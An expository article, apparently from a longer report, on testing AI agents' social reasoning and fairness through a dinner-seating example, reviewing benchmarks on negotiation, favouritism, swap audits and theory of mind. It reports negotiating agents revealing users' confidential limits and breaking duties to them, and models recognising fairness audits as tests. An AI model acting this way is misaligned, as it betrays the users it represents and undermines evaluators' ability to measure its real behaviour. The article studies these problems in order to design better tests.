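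Liu objects that when a language model plays the other side, as in Microsoft's benchmark, the result depends on that model, and nobody can measure how much a careless disclosure hurts the user. In Liu's test, the other side follows fixed rules. If the agent reveals the worst terms its user would accept, the other side offers exactly those terms and won't improve them. A scripted agent that negotiated carefully won 70% of the available value on average, and adding one sentence that revealed the user's limit reduced this to zero. Liu notes that this opponent is harsher than current language models, which often fail to exploit such information.

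Across 17 open-weight models, 48% of all agreements broke at least one duty to the user, such as keeping a confidence or asking before accepting certain terms. Individual models ranged from 18% to 96%. The models ran with little or no extended reasoning, and the test did not include the leading commercial models, so newer systems may do better. In 10% of the scenarios, no acceptable agreement exists, and the agent succeeds only by walking away.

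A group organiser could use similar limits. Ruth might let the agent move her away from the television without asking, but require it to check with her before seating her beside Daniel. *GroupTravelBench* already makes its agents ask before they change what a traveller wants, but it doesn't test whether they can keep a wish private while negotiating with the rest of the group.

Training can make models much tougher representatives. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Microsoft, reports that leading models often give up a contested position after little resistance. The researchers trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model on six kinds of negotiation, including the meeting and marketplace tasks. The trained model averaged 0.627 across the six, about the same as GPT-4.1 (0.625) and GPT-5.2 (0.613). Training it to negotiate as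 a buyer raised the share of its opening offers that were below its target price from 3% to 78%.

Giving in too easily could also be a fault in a host, because the guest who complained most would get the best seat. But Hua and colleagues train a model by rewarding it for what it wins for one side. If Ruth and Daniel each sent such an agent to arrange the seating, both might insist on the chair with the best view, and neither would be rewarded for considering where Lena would sit.

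## Favouritism the agent brings to the task

An agent negotiating for Ruth is supposed to take her side, but an agent seating the whole table isn't supposed to take anyone's. It may still favour some guests, and a score that counts satisfied wishes can't show this. Suppose Ruth hosts ten dinners, and at each one her son Daniel and her guest Lena have an equally strong wish for the only chair that faces the television. Two agents treat all the other wishes identically.

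| | Dinners where Daniel gets the chair | Dinners where Lena gets it | Share of these wishes met |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| Second agent | 5 | 5 | 50% |

The two agents get the same score at every dinner. None of the first agent's plans looks unfair on its own, because somebody has to miss out. But if it had tossed a coin each time, the chance of the same person winning all ten dinners would be about 1 in 500. The fairness formula in *GroupTravelBench* would not detect the pattern either, because it compares the best-off and worst-off travellers on one trip without recording who they are.

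Adding up each guest's points over the ten dinners would reveal the first agent's bias. If a different stranger took Lena's place at each dinner, researchers would have to add up the points by relationship instead, comparing the host's relatives with everyone else. They could also compare senior with junior colleagues, or men with women.

S³IT never forces this kind of choice, but agents tested on it still fail to meet many of the residents' wishes. The benchmark records each resident's age, gender and job, so researchers could break down the existing results by group.

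### Choosing a software team

*Once Upon a Team* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of pattern in the choice of software developers. The researchers divided 1,000 real profiles from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, into 100 groups of ten. Each group had two people from each of five countries: the United States, Brazil, India, the United Kingdom and Nigeria. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek Chat each picked six people from every group and gave each person one of 56 tasks. Each model did this ten times per group, which made 3,000 decisions in all.

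The researchers then estimated how a candidate's country and pronouns affected selection. They controlled for the biography's length and tone and for any mention of experience, seniority, education, employers, projects or particular technologies.

The results are odds ratios. The odds of selection are the chance that a model picks someone divided by the chance that it doesn't. With six places for ten people, the average candidate has a 60% chance, or odds of 1.5. An odds ratio of 0.79 multiplies those odds by 0.79, which lowers the chance to about 54%. The table compares each set of pronouns with he/him and each country with the United States. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

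| | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek Chat | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| They/them | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| She/her | 0.79 | 1.10* | 1.05* |
| Nigeria | 1.46 | 1.55 | 1.39 |
| Brazil | 1.02* | 1.55 | 1.43 |
| India | 1.06* | 1.53 | 1.05* |

The penalty for using they/them is very large. An odds ratio of 0.04 reduces a 60% chance of being selected to about 6%. The other effects are much smaller and less consistent. Parziale and colleagues write in their introduction that Nigerian candidates and those using she/her were less likely to be selected, but in their results all three models favoured Nigerian candidates over Americans, and only GPT-4o-mini penalised she/her.

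Even these smaller effects may be less certain than they look, because the analysis seems to treat the ten repeats for each group as separate evidence, although they concern the same ten people. In the worst case, where a model gave the same answer every time, the margins of error would be about three times as wide as reported. The they/them penalty would still be significant, but GPT-4o-mini's penalty for she/her and its preference for Nigerian candidates would not.

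The models also gave different groups different work. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were more likely to pick Nigerian candidates than Americans, but less than half as likely to give them organisational tasks rather than coding. All three models were less likely to give organisational tasks to candidates using she/her than to those using he/him, with ratios from 0.19 to 0.66. A test that checked only who joined the team would have missed this disadvantage in the work they were given. Similarly, an agent arranging seats could seat every guest but put the same people by the kitchen door each time.

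Parziale and colleagues also conclude that the models tended to give women clerical, communicative or supportive work, but their figures offer little support for this. Compared with coding, DeepSeek Chat gave candidates using she/her fewer clerical and supportive tasks, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave them fewer clerical ones.

These were real people with different biographies, so the controls may have missed a difference that influenced the models. The researchers describe their interpretation as hypotheses rather than causal claims. All three models are also old, and the researchers chose them partly for their low cost.

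Favouritism can benefit people with less status. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) found that when resources were scarce, GPT, Gemini and Claude models tended to favour people they perceived as disadvantaged, such as PhD candidates over tenured professors. Favouritism can also be unrelated to status. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026), models screening résumés preferred applicants who expressed trust in AI. An audit that checks only for favouritism towards people with more status could miss both.

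### Reporting a stranger or a relative

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tests how models respond to the closeness between two people, rather than to individual traits such as country or pronouns. In each prompt, someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary, and the culprit is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness. The crimes have four levels of severity. One fraud, for example, ranges from padding a travel claim by $20 to padding a department's travel budget by $20,000. The model answers one of three questions with yes or no and gives a reason.

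| Question | What it asks for | Average share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Is it right to report it? | A moral judgement | Above 90% |
| Do people report it? | A prediction about human behaviour | About 50% |
| Do you report it? | The model's own decision | Above 90% |

Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini, answered 1,296 prompts each. All six became less inclined to report the crime as the relationship grew closer, and more inclined as the crime grew worse. But closeness had far more effect on their predictions about people than on their moral judgements or their own decisions. When the witness's best friend had broken into a house, o3-mini answered that reporting was right because personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the duty to act, but predicted that loyalty would stop people from reporting the friend.

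The study concludes that models recognise that loyalty influences other people but follow stricter rules themselves. A simpler explanation is possible, because the prompts describe the culprit as "their sibling", meaning the witness's, and then ask what "you" would do. A model that takes this literally has no sibling of its own to protect. Replacing "their sibling" with "your sibling" would show how much of the difference comes from the wording. A person who reports a brother also risks losing that relationship, a risk the model doesn't face when it answers "yes".

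The evidence that the models predict people correctly is weak too. Four members of the research team judged 80 of the situations, and the models' predictions rose and fell in much the same way as their answers. But the team members judged whether each crime *should* be reported, not whether people *would* report it.

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave people and models the same dilemmas, each a choice between keeping a moral rule and breaking it to help someone. One version replaced a stranger with somebody close, such as a family member. Across 20 dilemmas, this change made 132 people 12.2 percentage points more likely to choose to break the rule, while spelling out the good consequences of breaking it made them only 8.3 points more likely to do so. Most of the 22 models responded more to the consequences than to the relationship.

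A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't necessarily react as people did when the relationship changed. An agent arranging seats could likewise treat strangers as a human host would, but give family ties too much or too little weight. Its plan might also depend on whether the user asks for "a fair seating plan", which calls for a moral judgement, or "the seating this family would expect", which calls for a prediction. Nobody seems to have tested whether the wording changes who gets the best seats.

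### Predicting a bias and acting on it

People often respond more strongly to the feelings of someone from their own group (the *in-group*) than to those of an outsider (the *out-group*). In *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) tested whether language models reproduce this difference. They assigned a model an identity, such as "a white person", and gave it one of 6,050 short accounts of an emotional event, such as feeling sad after a job rejection. The model then predicted, from 0 to 100, how strongly the person in the account had felt the emotion. The researchers varied the race or ethnicity, nationality or religion of both the model's assigned identity and the person in the account, while keeping the event the same.

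The models usually predicted stronger feelings when the two people belonged to the same group. Measured in standard deviations of the average predictions for different pairings, the gap averaged 2.11 across all the tests for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.20 for Qwen-2-7B, 0.77 for Mistral-7B and 0.13 for Llama-3.1-70B. With the standard prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's gap for race equalled about 27 points out of 100. Llama-3.1-70B sometimes predicted slightly stronger feelings between people of different religions than between people of the same religion.

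Hou and colleagues use the predictions as a stand-in for empathy, which they don't believe language models are capable of. A model told to be a white person may be predicting, perhaps correctly, how a biased human would answer, so the gap doesn't show that the models care less about outsiders. Prompts that told Llama-3.1-8B to stick closely to its assigned identity generally widened the gap, which fits this explanation.

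A prediction starts to do harm when an agent bases a decision on it. Suppose an agent working for Ruth kept notes on the guests and rated the remark "I'd rather not sit near the kitchen" as a strong wish from someone of Ruth's nationality but a weak one from a foreigner. When their wishes clashed, the foreigner would usually lose, even though the agent followed its own notes impartially. Researchers could test for this by giving an agent identical remarks from guests of different backgrounds and comparing its ratings.

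In matchmaking, a prediction about how well a match will work can easily become a decision about whom to match. *Sima AIunty* (Naik, Kar and colleagues, 2026) used 200 anonymised profiles from an Indian marriage website and made 25 versions of each, combining five castes with five income levels. Caste is a hereditary system of social rank, with Brahmins at the top and Dalits, whom others once called "untouchables", at the bottom. Five models rated each version from 1 to 10 for social acceptance, cultural compatibility and marital stability, from the point of view of a man or woman of a stated caste who was "open to love but comes from a traditional family".

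The models rated same-caste partners up to about 30% higher than partners from another caste. Ratings fell as the distance between the castes grew, with an extra penalty for Dalits. BharatGPT, a model built for Indian users, also gave Dalits lower ratings.

A low rating may accurately predict what a traditional family would say, and Naik and colleagues accordingly present the ratings as tied to the stated point of view, not as the models' own preferences. But if a matchmaking agent used the ratings to decide whom to introduce, without asking clients whether they shared the family's prejudice, it would be enforcing that prejudice on their behalf. A Dalit man might never meet a Brahmin woman who would have ignored her family's objections.

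### When kinship should count

An agent can use a family tie to guess what people want, for instance that a grandmother would like to be near her grandchildren. This is rarely objectionable, as long as the agent checks its guess by asking. The agent can also give a relative's wishes extra weight when they clash with someone else's. Whether that is proper depends on the purpose of the arrangement.

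At a family dinner, it can be reasonable to give relatives' wishes extra weight. The family is there to spend time together, and a colleague who came along with one of them would be unlikely to feel wronged if the host's mother got the comfortable chair. A host who gave a stranger's mild wish the same weight as her own mother's might seem cold. Age can matter for similar reasons, and many families would let an elderly relative choose a seat first.

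A work team exists to do a job, so its members should be judged on what they can contribute. If a manager's nephew always gets the most interesting task, his colleagues lose experience that could help their careers and have less reason to trust later decisions. The agent should still know that the two are related so that it can keep more distance between them, since many employers wouldn't let the manager supervise the nephew or review his work.

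Some situations fall between these cases. At a wedding, most guests expect the couple's parents to sit near the couple, but they may resent it if one partner's relatives get all the good tables. In a family business, granting a daughter's wish to work with her father might be sound succession planning or nepotism. An agent can't tell which from the word "daughter" alone, so it should ask whoever is responsible what rule to follow.

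Sauter and Schirmer make a similar distinction between two uses of AI. A legal AI system might need to keep to its rules whoever is involved, while a personal assistant might need to reflect its user's loyalties. They could raise or lower a small model's sensitivity to relationships by adjusting its internal activity, so developers may eventually be able to set it for each use. A benchmark would then have to state which setting counts as correct, because a single rule for all arrangements would penalise an agent for behaving well at either the family dinner or the office.

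### Swapping names and relationships

The simplest way to detect favouritism is a swap audit. Researchers give the agent the same problem twice, exchanging two people's names or relationships but leaving every wish unchanged, and compare the arrangements. Changing a relationship label can also test whether a model understands the relationship, but in a swap audit researchers look at who gains from the change.

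Consider the chair that faces the television again. In the first version, the notes describe Daniel as the host's cousin and Lena as the host's colleague. In the second, Lena is the cousin and Daniel is the colleague. Suppose researchers did this with 200 different dinners and got these results:

| Who gets the chair | Number of dinners | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The same person in both versions | 130 | The relationship made no difference |
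| The cousin in both versions | 50 | The agent favoured the relative |
| The colleague in both versions | 20 | The agent favoured the non-relative |

Only the last two rows help measure favouritism. If relationships had no effect, the two counts would be about equal, and a split as uneven as 50 to 20 would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand audits. Whether favouring the cousin is a fault depends on the occasion. If the researchers had instead exchanged names that suggest different ethnic groups, a consistent advantage for one group would be hard to defend at any event.

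In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used the same kind of count for job applications. They asked 14 models to judge 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one name was typical of Black Americans and the other of white Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, accepted only the white-sounding candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-sounding one in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Every later model had either no clear gap or one in the opposite direction, of up to 3.01 points. The results of an audit therefore apply only to the model tested, and a company that updates its agent would have to repeat the audit.

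In seating tests, the contested wishes must not depend on the labels. A wish to face the television would work, but a wish to sit with family changes its meaning when Daniel stops being a relative. The dinners also need real conflicts between guests' wishes. The researchers should use the same written conversations in both versions, because a simulated guest with a new name or relationship might describe its wishes differently. A second audit could let the guests have new conversations with the agent, to see whether it questions relatives more thoroughly than strangers.

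An agent's plans also vary from one run to the next, so a changed plan isn't enough to prove favouritism. Researchers should run each version several times and compare how often each person gets what they want.

Models can also recognise an audit, as Vohra and Ravikiran found in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026). They tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. When four candidates differed only in name, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked in an open question what such a request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When the candidates also differed in quality, only 2% of the answers mentioned fairness or bias. A seating audit should therefore hide the swapped detail among guests with varied wishes, and never show the agent both versions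 in the same conversation.

None of the 36 comparisons between demographic groups that Vohra and Ravikiran had planned showed a reliable difference. List order mattered at least as much as race, since the candidate listed first gained an average of 0.11 places in the ranking. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties so that the models wouldn't have to make arbitrary choices, but a seating agent can't allow ties because two people can't share a chair. If its notes always list family first and it gives the chair to whoever comes first, it will look as though it favours relatives. Researchers should therefore run every swap with the guests in both orders.

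An audit may also find no bias because it was too small to detect any. Vohra and Ravikiran tested their method by adding artificial bias to the triage rankings. It measured an added difference of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably tell a difference of 0.10 from zero. For a seating audit, researchers could build an agent that gives the cousin the chair in 60% of clashes instead of 50%. Ten dinners would almost never reveal this bias, because even an unbiased agent would favour one of the two guests at least seven times in about a third of ten-dinner trials.

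## Telling understanding from reliance on surface cues

Small changes like those in a swap audit can also show whether an agent understood what its guests said or only reacted to a surface cue, such as the word "quarrel".

Nobody can observe understanding directly, but it should affect an agent's plans in two ways. The agent should satisfy the same wishes when the wording changes but the social facts don't, such as when Ruth's statement "Daniel and I are not speaking" is paraphrased. It should change its plan when the facts change, even if the wording barely does.

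| What Ruth says instead | What has changed | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| "My son and I have broken off contact." | The wording | Still keep them apart |
| "Daniel and I are now speaking." | The facts | Stop keeping them apart |

Researchers need to test how agents respond both to new wording and to new facts, because an agent could pass either test alone without understanding the guests. New wording would have no effect on an agent that ignored its guests completely, and an agent that seated people at random would often change its plan when the facts changed.

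### Trivial changes to familiar stories

In 2023, Tomer Ullman reported that GPT-3 could pass simple tests of false belief but failed them after changes that people would find trivial. Natalie Shapira and colleagues gave a similar warning that year. In their paper's title, they asked whether models had a theory of mind or were like Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

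Ullman's published examples may be in newer models' training data. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) therefore uses 14 new questions based on the same principles. In one, Jake puts children's toys in a shoe box, closes it, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. Claude, with extended reasoning switched off, answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, because the label would override his memory. It corrected itself when the researchers asked why.

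On ten of the questions, four models with extended reasoning scored between 85% and 100%, while Claude without it scored 70%. On the other four questions, GPT-5 scored 25% and the other models scored zero. In one of these four, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. Presumably, the question was meant to differ from the classic story in that the flower is in plain view when Adu comes home.

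De Haan and colleagues suggest that this difference is obvious only to someone who can picture the scene. The model may instead have matched the question to a famous story and not checked the details. Fourteen questions are too few to settle which explanation is right, but they show that extended reasoning removes many of these errors and leaves some almost unchanged.

### The same facts in other words

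A seating agent has to infer unstated family relationships. If Julia is Ben's sister and Ben is Eric's father, Julia is Eric's aunt. Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, tested whether models can do this equally well when the relationships have unfamiliar names. Each of 500 family puzzles had two versions. One used ordinary words such as "parent" and "siblings". The other defined invented words, such as "nuk" for "is a parent of" and "wug" for "is a sibling of", and used them to state the same facts. Both versions had the same question and correct answer.

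The table below shows the percentage of correct answers when the models replied without visible reasoning and when they could first reason for up to 512 tokens (roughly 400 words).

| Model | Ordinary words, no reasoning | Invented words, no reasoning | Ordinary words, with reasoning | Invented words, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6 | 29.0 | 83.6 | 84.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8 | 70.2 | 99.8 | 98.6 |
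| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2 | 86.2 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4 | 93.0 | 96.8 | 95.4 |

Without reasoning, all four models scored 5.4 to 35.6 points lower with invented words, and each gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. In one puzzle, Adam and Kevin are married and Iris is Kevin's parent. When the puzzle used ordinary words, all four models correctly answered that Adam is Iris's son-in-law. With invented words, three answered "husband", which is Adam's relationship to Kevin.

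Some of the gap has little to do with reasoning about families. Qwen3.8-27B often gave answers that weren't on the list of accepted terms, such as "grandchild" instead of "grandson", and did this more often with invented words. Among its answers that were on the list, 82.0% were correct with ordinary words and 57.3% with invented ones. Qwen3.8-Max's gap came mostly from great-aunts and great-uncles. Without them, the gap was 1.4 points, which could be chance. The definitions also made the prompts longer, and the facts sometimes came in a different order, so the experiment measures the combined effect of these changes and the new words.

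The gap also depended on the instructions. In a harder set of puzzles, again without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B did 35.6 points better with ordinary words than with invented ones. When the prompt listed the 15 possible answers, the gap shrank to 4.0 points. With the same list, Qwen3.8-27B did 9.8 points better with invented words than with ordinary ones. Pashby concludes that how well the models handle the same relationships varies with the presentation, but that the difference isn't a fixed inability.

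The gap between real and invented words shows that a correct answer about an "aunt" can depend partly on the familiarity of the word. It doesn't show that models lack something people have, because no people took the test and most would probably find invented words harder too. Reasoning at length, which a seating agent can usually do, nearly removed the gap. But with only 32 tokens for reasoning, all four models did worse on invented words than they had with their reasoning mode switched off.

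Changes that leave a problem's logic alone can also disrupt models' performance on problems that aren't social. In *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, Verma (2026) used pigeonhole puzzles, which ask, for example, whether four pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only three. The answer is no, as it would be for four guests and three chairs. The prompts state each puzzle as logical rules about numbered variables. For each of five puzzles, Verma made 15 new versions by renumbering the variables and shuffling the rules, which can't affect the answer.

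Llama 3.3 70B solved all five original puzzles but only 5 of the 75 shuffled versions. Llama 4 Maverick also solved 5 of the shuffled versions but none of the originals, so its success rate had almost no room to fall.

Verma also made the opposite change, writing solvable puzzles that looked like pigeonhole puzzles. Llama 3.3 wrongly called 18.8% of these impossible, compared with 2.1% of other solvable puzzles of similar size. This suggests that the resemblance to the pigeonhole puzzle sometimes misled it. Llama 4 showed a difference of only 2.1 points, and neither model met the threshold Verma had set in advance for such an effect. Both models are old and the shuffling test used only five basic puzzles, so these results are mainly a warning to test designers. A seating test that always lists guests in the same order and numbers chairs the same way can't reveal whether an agent depends on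 that layout.

### The same choice in a different story

Researchers can also replace the whole story and keep its logic. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to predict a character's choice in two stories that match point by point.

| | Fruit story | Film story |
|---|---|---|
| The easy option | A box beside the character | A film that starts in 5 minutes |
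| The costly option | A basket 50 steps away | A film that starts in 90 minutes |
| What the character has beliefs about but can't check | Whether each holds apples, oranges or both | Whether each film is action, romance or both |

A sensible character chooses the harder option only if they believe the easy one offers nothing but the fruit or type of film they dislike. The researchers tested every combination of beliefs, likes and actual contents, 243 in each story.

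In both stories, GPT-4o's predictions fitted a formula for this kind of sensible choice better than they fitted simpler formulas that left out beliefs, desires or costs. A test with only one story would have made the model look fairly competent. But the correlation between its predictions in the fruit story and the film story was only 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the model instead had to infer what the character believed or wanted from what they had chosen, the correlation between the stories was 0.78 for beliefs and only 0.18 for desires.

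GPT-4o's answers within a single story weren't reliably consistent either. For example, the researchers could ask it which beliefs and desires explained why the character had walked to the basket, then check whether it predicted that a character with those beliefs and desires would walk there. GPT-4o often failed this check. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that it had no single, general model of how beliefs and desires lead to action.

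The evidence about differences between the stories is less conclusive. Walking 50 steps takes less than a minute, while choosing the later film means waiting an extra 85 minutes, so a person might reasonably be more confident about one choice than the other. The researchers compared GPT-4o with a formula, not with people who had answered both sets of questions. They also tested only that model, in November 2024, and newer models have since overtaken it.

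Even so, changing the story is useful in seating tests. An agent that understood how much Omar wanted to sit with Daniel at a dinner should also understand it on a coach trip, where the seats are in pairs and changing places is harder.

### Harder questions and altered questions

*Social-R1* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToMBench-Hard, a set of 800 multiple-choice questions designed to defeat shortcuts. In one, Mary and Mike see a hammer on top of a transparent box. Mike leaves, and Mary puts the hammer inside. The question asks where Mary thinks Mike will believe the hammer is when he returns. The correct answer is "in the box", because he can see through it. A model that followed the pattern of the marble story would answer "on the box".

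GPT-5 scored 87% on ToM-RL, an easier public test, and 56% on ToMBench-Hard. On the same two tests, o3 scored 88% and 59%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 87% and 61%. The paper gives the human score on ToMBench-Hard as 87% in one place and 89% in another. Wu and colleagues call the gap between the models' scores on the two tests a "shortcut illusion", meaning that the high scores on the easier test reflected familiar patterns rather than social reasoning.

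The comparison can't show that a model relied on a shortcut, because the two tests contain different questions. A model could score lower on one test because its questions are harder. To show that it relied on a shortcut, researchers would have to ask the same question with and without the cue.

Some of the official answers are also doubtful. In one question, Isabella loves rainforests and wildlife, her mother prefers museums, and Isabella invites Ethan on a trip. According to the answer key, she invites him to a museum. DeepSeek-R1 was marked wrong for choosing a rainforest trek, though nothing in the story suggests that Ethan likes museums. The question closely resembles another in which James, a lawyer, invites Emily, a painter, to an event, and an art gallery is the sensible choice. A model could get both questions right by picking whatever the host doesn't like, so the Isabella question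 rewards the kind of shortcut that the test is supposed to catch.

Other questions like this could help explain why GPT-5 scored 26% on questions about intentions, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It scored 87% on the same type of question in the original ToMBench. A strong model may score this low because the traps mislead it, or because its interpretation differs from the answer key's.

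Wu and colleagues offer more direct evidence from another benchmark, SimpleToM, which has different questions about the same story. GPT-5 correctly answered 98% of questions about a person's state of mind, 74% about what the person would do, and 49% about how to judge the person's behaviour. In runs labelled as including the state of mind, both lower scores rose to 99%. The model could evidently work out what the person knew, but often didn't use this when answering the other questions.

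### Reversing the rules of the house

The best evidence that models can respond to the facts rather than to familiar patterns comes from the Lunar New Year edition of *LUDIUS*, the household-robot benchmark. A robot might get these episodes right by relying on what it already knows about Korean customs and ignoring the rules it was given. Kim and colleagues therefore reversed the rules in 11 episodes, for example by requiring the robot to serve children before elders.

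Seven leading models made 77 attempts at these episodes under the original rules. They passed 57, and in 56 of those cases the same model also passed when the rule was reversed. A model that relied on the usual custom would have passed the original version and failed the reversed one, so such reliance can explain at most one of the 57 passes.

The figure leaves out the 20 attempts that failed under the original rules. This is reasonable for checking what produced the passes, but it means 56 out of 57 isn't an overall success rate for following unfamiliar rules. The cases also come from one family and only 11 episodes, and Kim and colleagues warn that the result doesn't establish that models can adapt to other households or cultures.

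LUDIUS and the kinship puzzles changed different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. LUDIUS gave the robot a new rule in ordinary words, while the kinship puzzles expressed familiar relationships in invented words. LUDIUS also tested stronger models and let them act over several steps instead of requiring a one-word reply.

But a stated rule is also an explicit cue. The robot had to notice the rule, remember it and apply it against its expectations. That ability is useful in a home with unusual customs, but the robot didn't have to discover the custom by watching who got served first, or judge whether a guest would feel insulted. S³IT's near-human scores for avoiding conflict have a similar limit, since Sun and colleagues attribute them to conflicts with "explicit textual cues".

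### How a narrow test comes to stand for a broad ability

Readers can easily overlook limits like these when a benchmark's name refers to "social intelligence". Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues (2026), in *Theory Trace Card*, call this a "validity illusion". For example, some tests of empathy ask a model to name the emotion in a short text. Psychologists also count concern for the other person as part of empathy, and a model could name every emotion correctly and still reply in a way that makes someone feel worse. If researchers report only a 95% score for empathy, readers can't tell that the test left out concern.

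The paper builds on the work of Michael Kane, who studied how people justify conclusions from test scores. For S³IT, the reasoning from a score to a broad claim might go like this:

1. The program gave the agent a high conflict score, so it kept most quarrelling guests from sitting side by side.
2. It did this at 70 varied dinners, so it can probably do it at other dinners of the same kind.
3. It can therefore handle conflict between people.

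The first two steps are fairly safe if the score is well above a random plan's. The third needs separate evidence because it introduces situations the test never included, such as a guest who hides a quarrel or one who would be hurt by being moved.

Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues propose that every such benchmark come with a short card describing the theory behind it, the parts of the ability it tests, its task and scoring, and the conclusions its results can support. According to their card for a well-known set of false-belief tests, for example, the tests cover tracking beliefs but not understanding emotions. They haven't published a card for S³IT, so the one below is a proposal.

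| Part of the card | Proposed entry for S³IT |
|---|---|
| Theory | Social reasoning means using people's stated wishes and known relationships, and fitting them to a physical room |
| Parts tested | Questioning guests, recording their answers, interpreting groups such as "peers", understanding the room and finding a good plan |
| Task and scoring | The agent proposes a seating plan, and a program checks each wish and whether quarrelling guests are neighbours |
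| What a high conflict score supports | The agent can act on quarrels that cooperative guests report |
| What it doesn't support | Claims about quarrels that guests hide, clashes between strangers, or relationships that change |

A card can't show whether a model relied on a surface cue, and two researchers might fill in the same card differently. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues consider such disagreements useful because they reveal hidden assumptions. For S³IT, one researcher might list "interpreting groups such as 'peers'" as social knowledge, while another calls it guessing how the program defines them.

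### Does it matter what produces the right answer?

A host might argue that an agent's inner workings don't matter if its plans consistently please the guests. De Haan and colleagues take a similar position for the purposes of their study. Following Alan Turing, they count an agent as having a skill if it acts as though it does.

This reply is persuasive when an agent's future work will be much like its tests. The wedding-seating program by Lewis and Carroll, for example, works well without understanding people. If all of a company's staff filled in a form with a box labelled "please seat me away from", an agent that reacted only to that box would serve them well.

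Muchovej and colleagues argue that why a model succeeds matters because it affects how far people can trust the model in new situations. A model with a sound general account of how beliefs and desires lead to actions should also make reasonable judgements in situations far from its training data, while one that has learned many separate patterns may fail when none of them fits.

The disagreement is therefore largely about how varied the agent's future work will be. Both sides can use the same evidence, because a model that fails when someone rewords a sentence doesn't succeed consistently. De Haan and colleagues agree that Ullman's criticism makes sense even under their practical definition of a skill, since the weakness appears in the model's answers.

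Even when an agent's average score is high, knowing which cue it relies on helps predict who will suffer from its mistakes. An agent that reacted only to words such as "quarrel" and "argument" might do well with 95 guests out of 100. The other five, who would lose out at every dinner, would probably be those who speak indirectly, perhaps because they are shy or because their family considers it rude to discuss a dispute with outsiders.

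### Three proposed seating tests

Researchers could apply these methods to seating with *minimal pairs*, each made of two versions of a problem that differ in one small detail. The three pairs below are proposals, not parts of S³IT or any other benchmark. Each uses a round table for six and gives the agent a correct description of the room.

| What the pair tests | Version in which the two should sit apart | Version in which they should sit together |
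|---|---|---|
| A quarrel that nobody names | Ruth: "Daniel sent me flowers on Sunday. I put them straight in the bin." | Ruth: "Daniel sent me flowers on Sunday. I put them straight in the window." |
| Strangers who conflict | Omar: "I review restaurants. Last week I was brutal about the Blue Door." | Omar: "I review restaurants. Last week I was brutal about the Red Lion." |
| Relatives who have reconciled | Ruth: "Daniel and I fell out at Easter. He came to apologise, and I sent him away." | Ruth: "Daniel and I fell out at Easter. He came to apologise, and I asked him to stay." |

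Each pair also needs a reason for the two guests to sit together when nothing prevents it. In the pairs about Ruth, Daniel says both times that he would like to sit beside his mother if she is happy with that. In the pair about strangers, Lena owns the Blue Door and hopes to sit beside someone who gardens, and Omar is the only gardener.

The agent should get credit only if it seats the guests correctly in both versions. At a table for six, random seating would be correct in both 24% of the time (60% × 40%). An agent that always separated relatives would score zero on the pairs about Ruth, as would one that ignored every quarrel. With 100 such pairs, random seating would be unlikely to score above about 33.

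Neither version in the pair about flowers contains a word for conflict, so an agent that searched for such words would seat Ruth beside Daniel both times. Researchers could add a version with a misleading cue, in which Ruth says, "Daniel and I quarrelled over the crossword all afternoon. I haven't laughed so much in years." The same agent would separate them because of the word "quarrelled", even though Ruth enjoyed the afternoon.

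Ruth's remark about the bin isn't conclusive, because she might have hay fever. In a live conversation, a good agent would ask her about it. Researchers could therefore give the agent a fixed transcript to see what it infers from the remark, then run a second version in which it talks to a simulated Ruth who tells the truth about the quarrel only if asked. The second version would test whether the agent notices that it needs to ask, but researchers would have to check that the simulated Ruth didn't mention the quarrel unprompted.

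The pair about strangers goes against S³IT's assumption that people who don't know each other have no conflicts. Omar and Lena have never met, and neither mentions the other. To find the conflict, the agent has to connect Omar's remark with the name of Lena's restaurant, which it learned in a different conversation. This gets harder in larger parties because there are more pairs of people to check.

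In the pair about a reconciliation, both versions contain the words "fell out" and "apologise", and only the ending shows whether the quarrel is over. Researchers could make the test more demanding by giving the agent its own notes from an earlier dinner, which rate the quarrel as strong, so that it has to revise them. They could also add a version in which Ruth has forgiven Daniel but he is still angry, which an agent would get wrong if it asked only Ruth.

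Researchers should also reword each version several times without changing its meaning, list the guests in a different order and renumber the chairs. The agent should still treat the two guests correctly each time, but its seating plan can vary because several plans may be equally good. As in a swap audit, they would also need to repeat some prompts word for word to allow for variation between runs.

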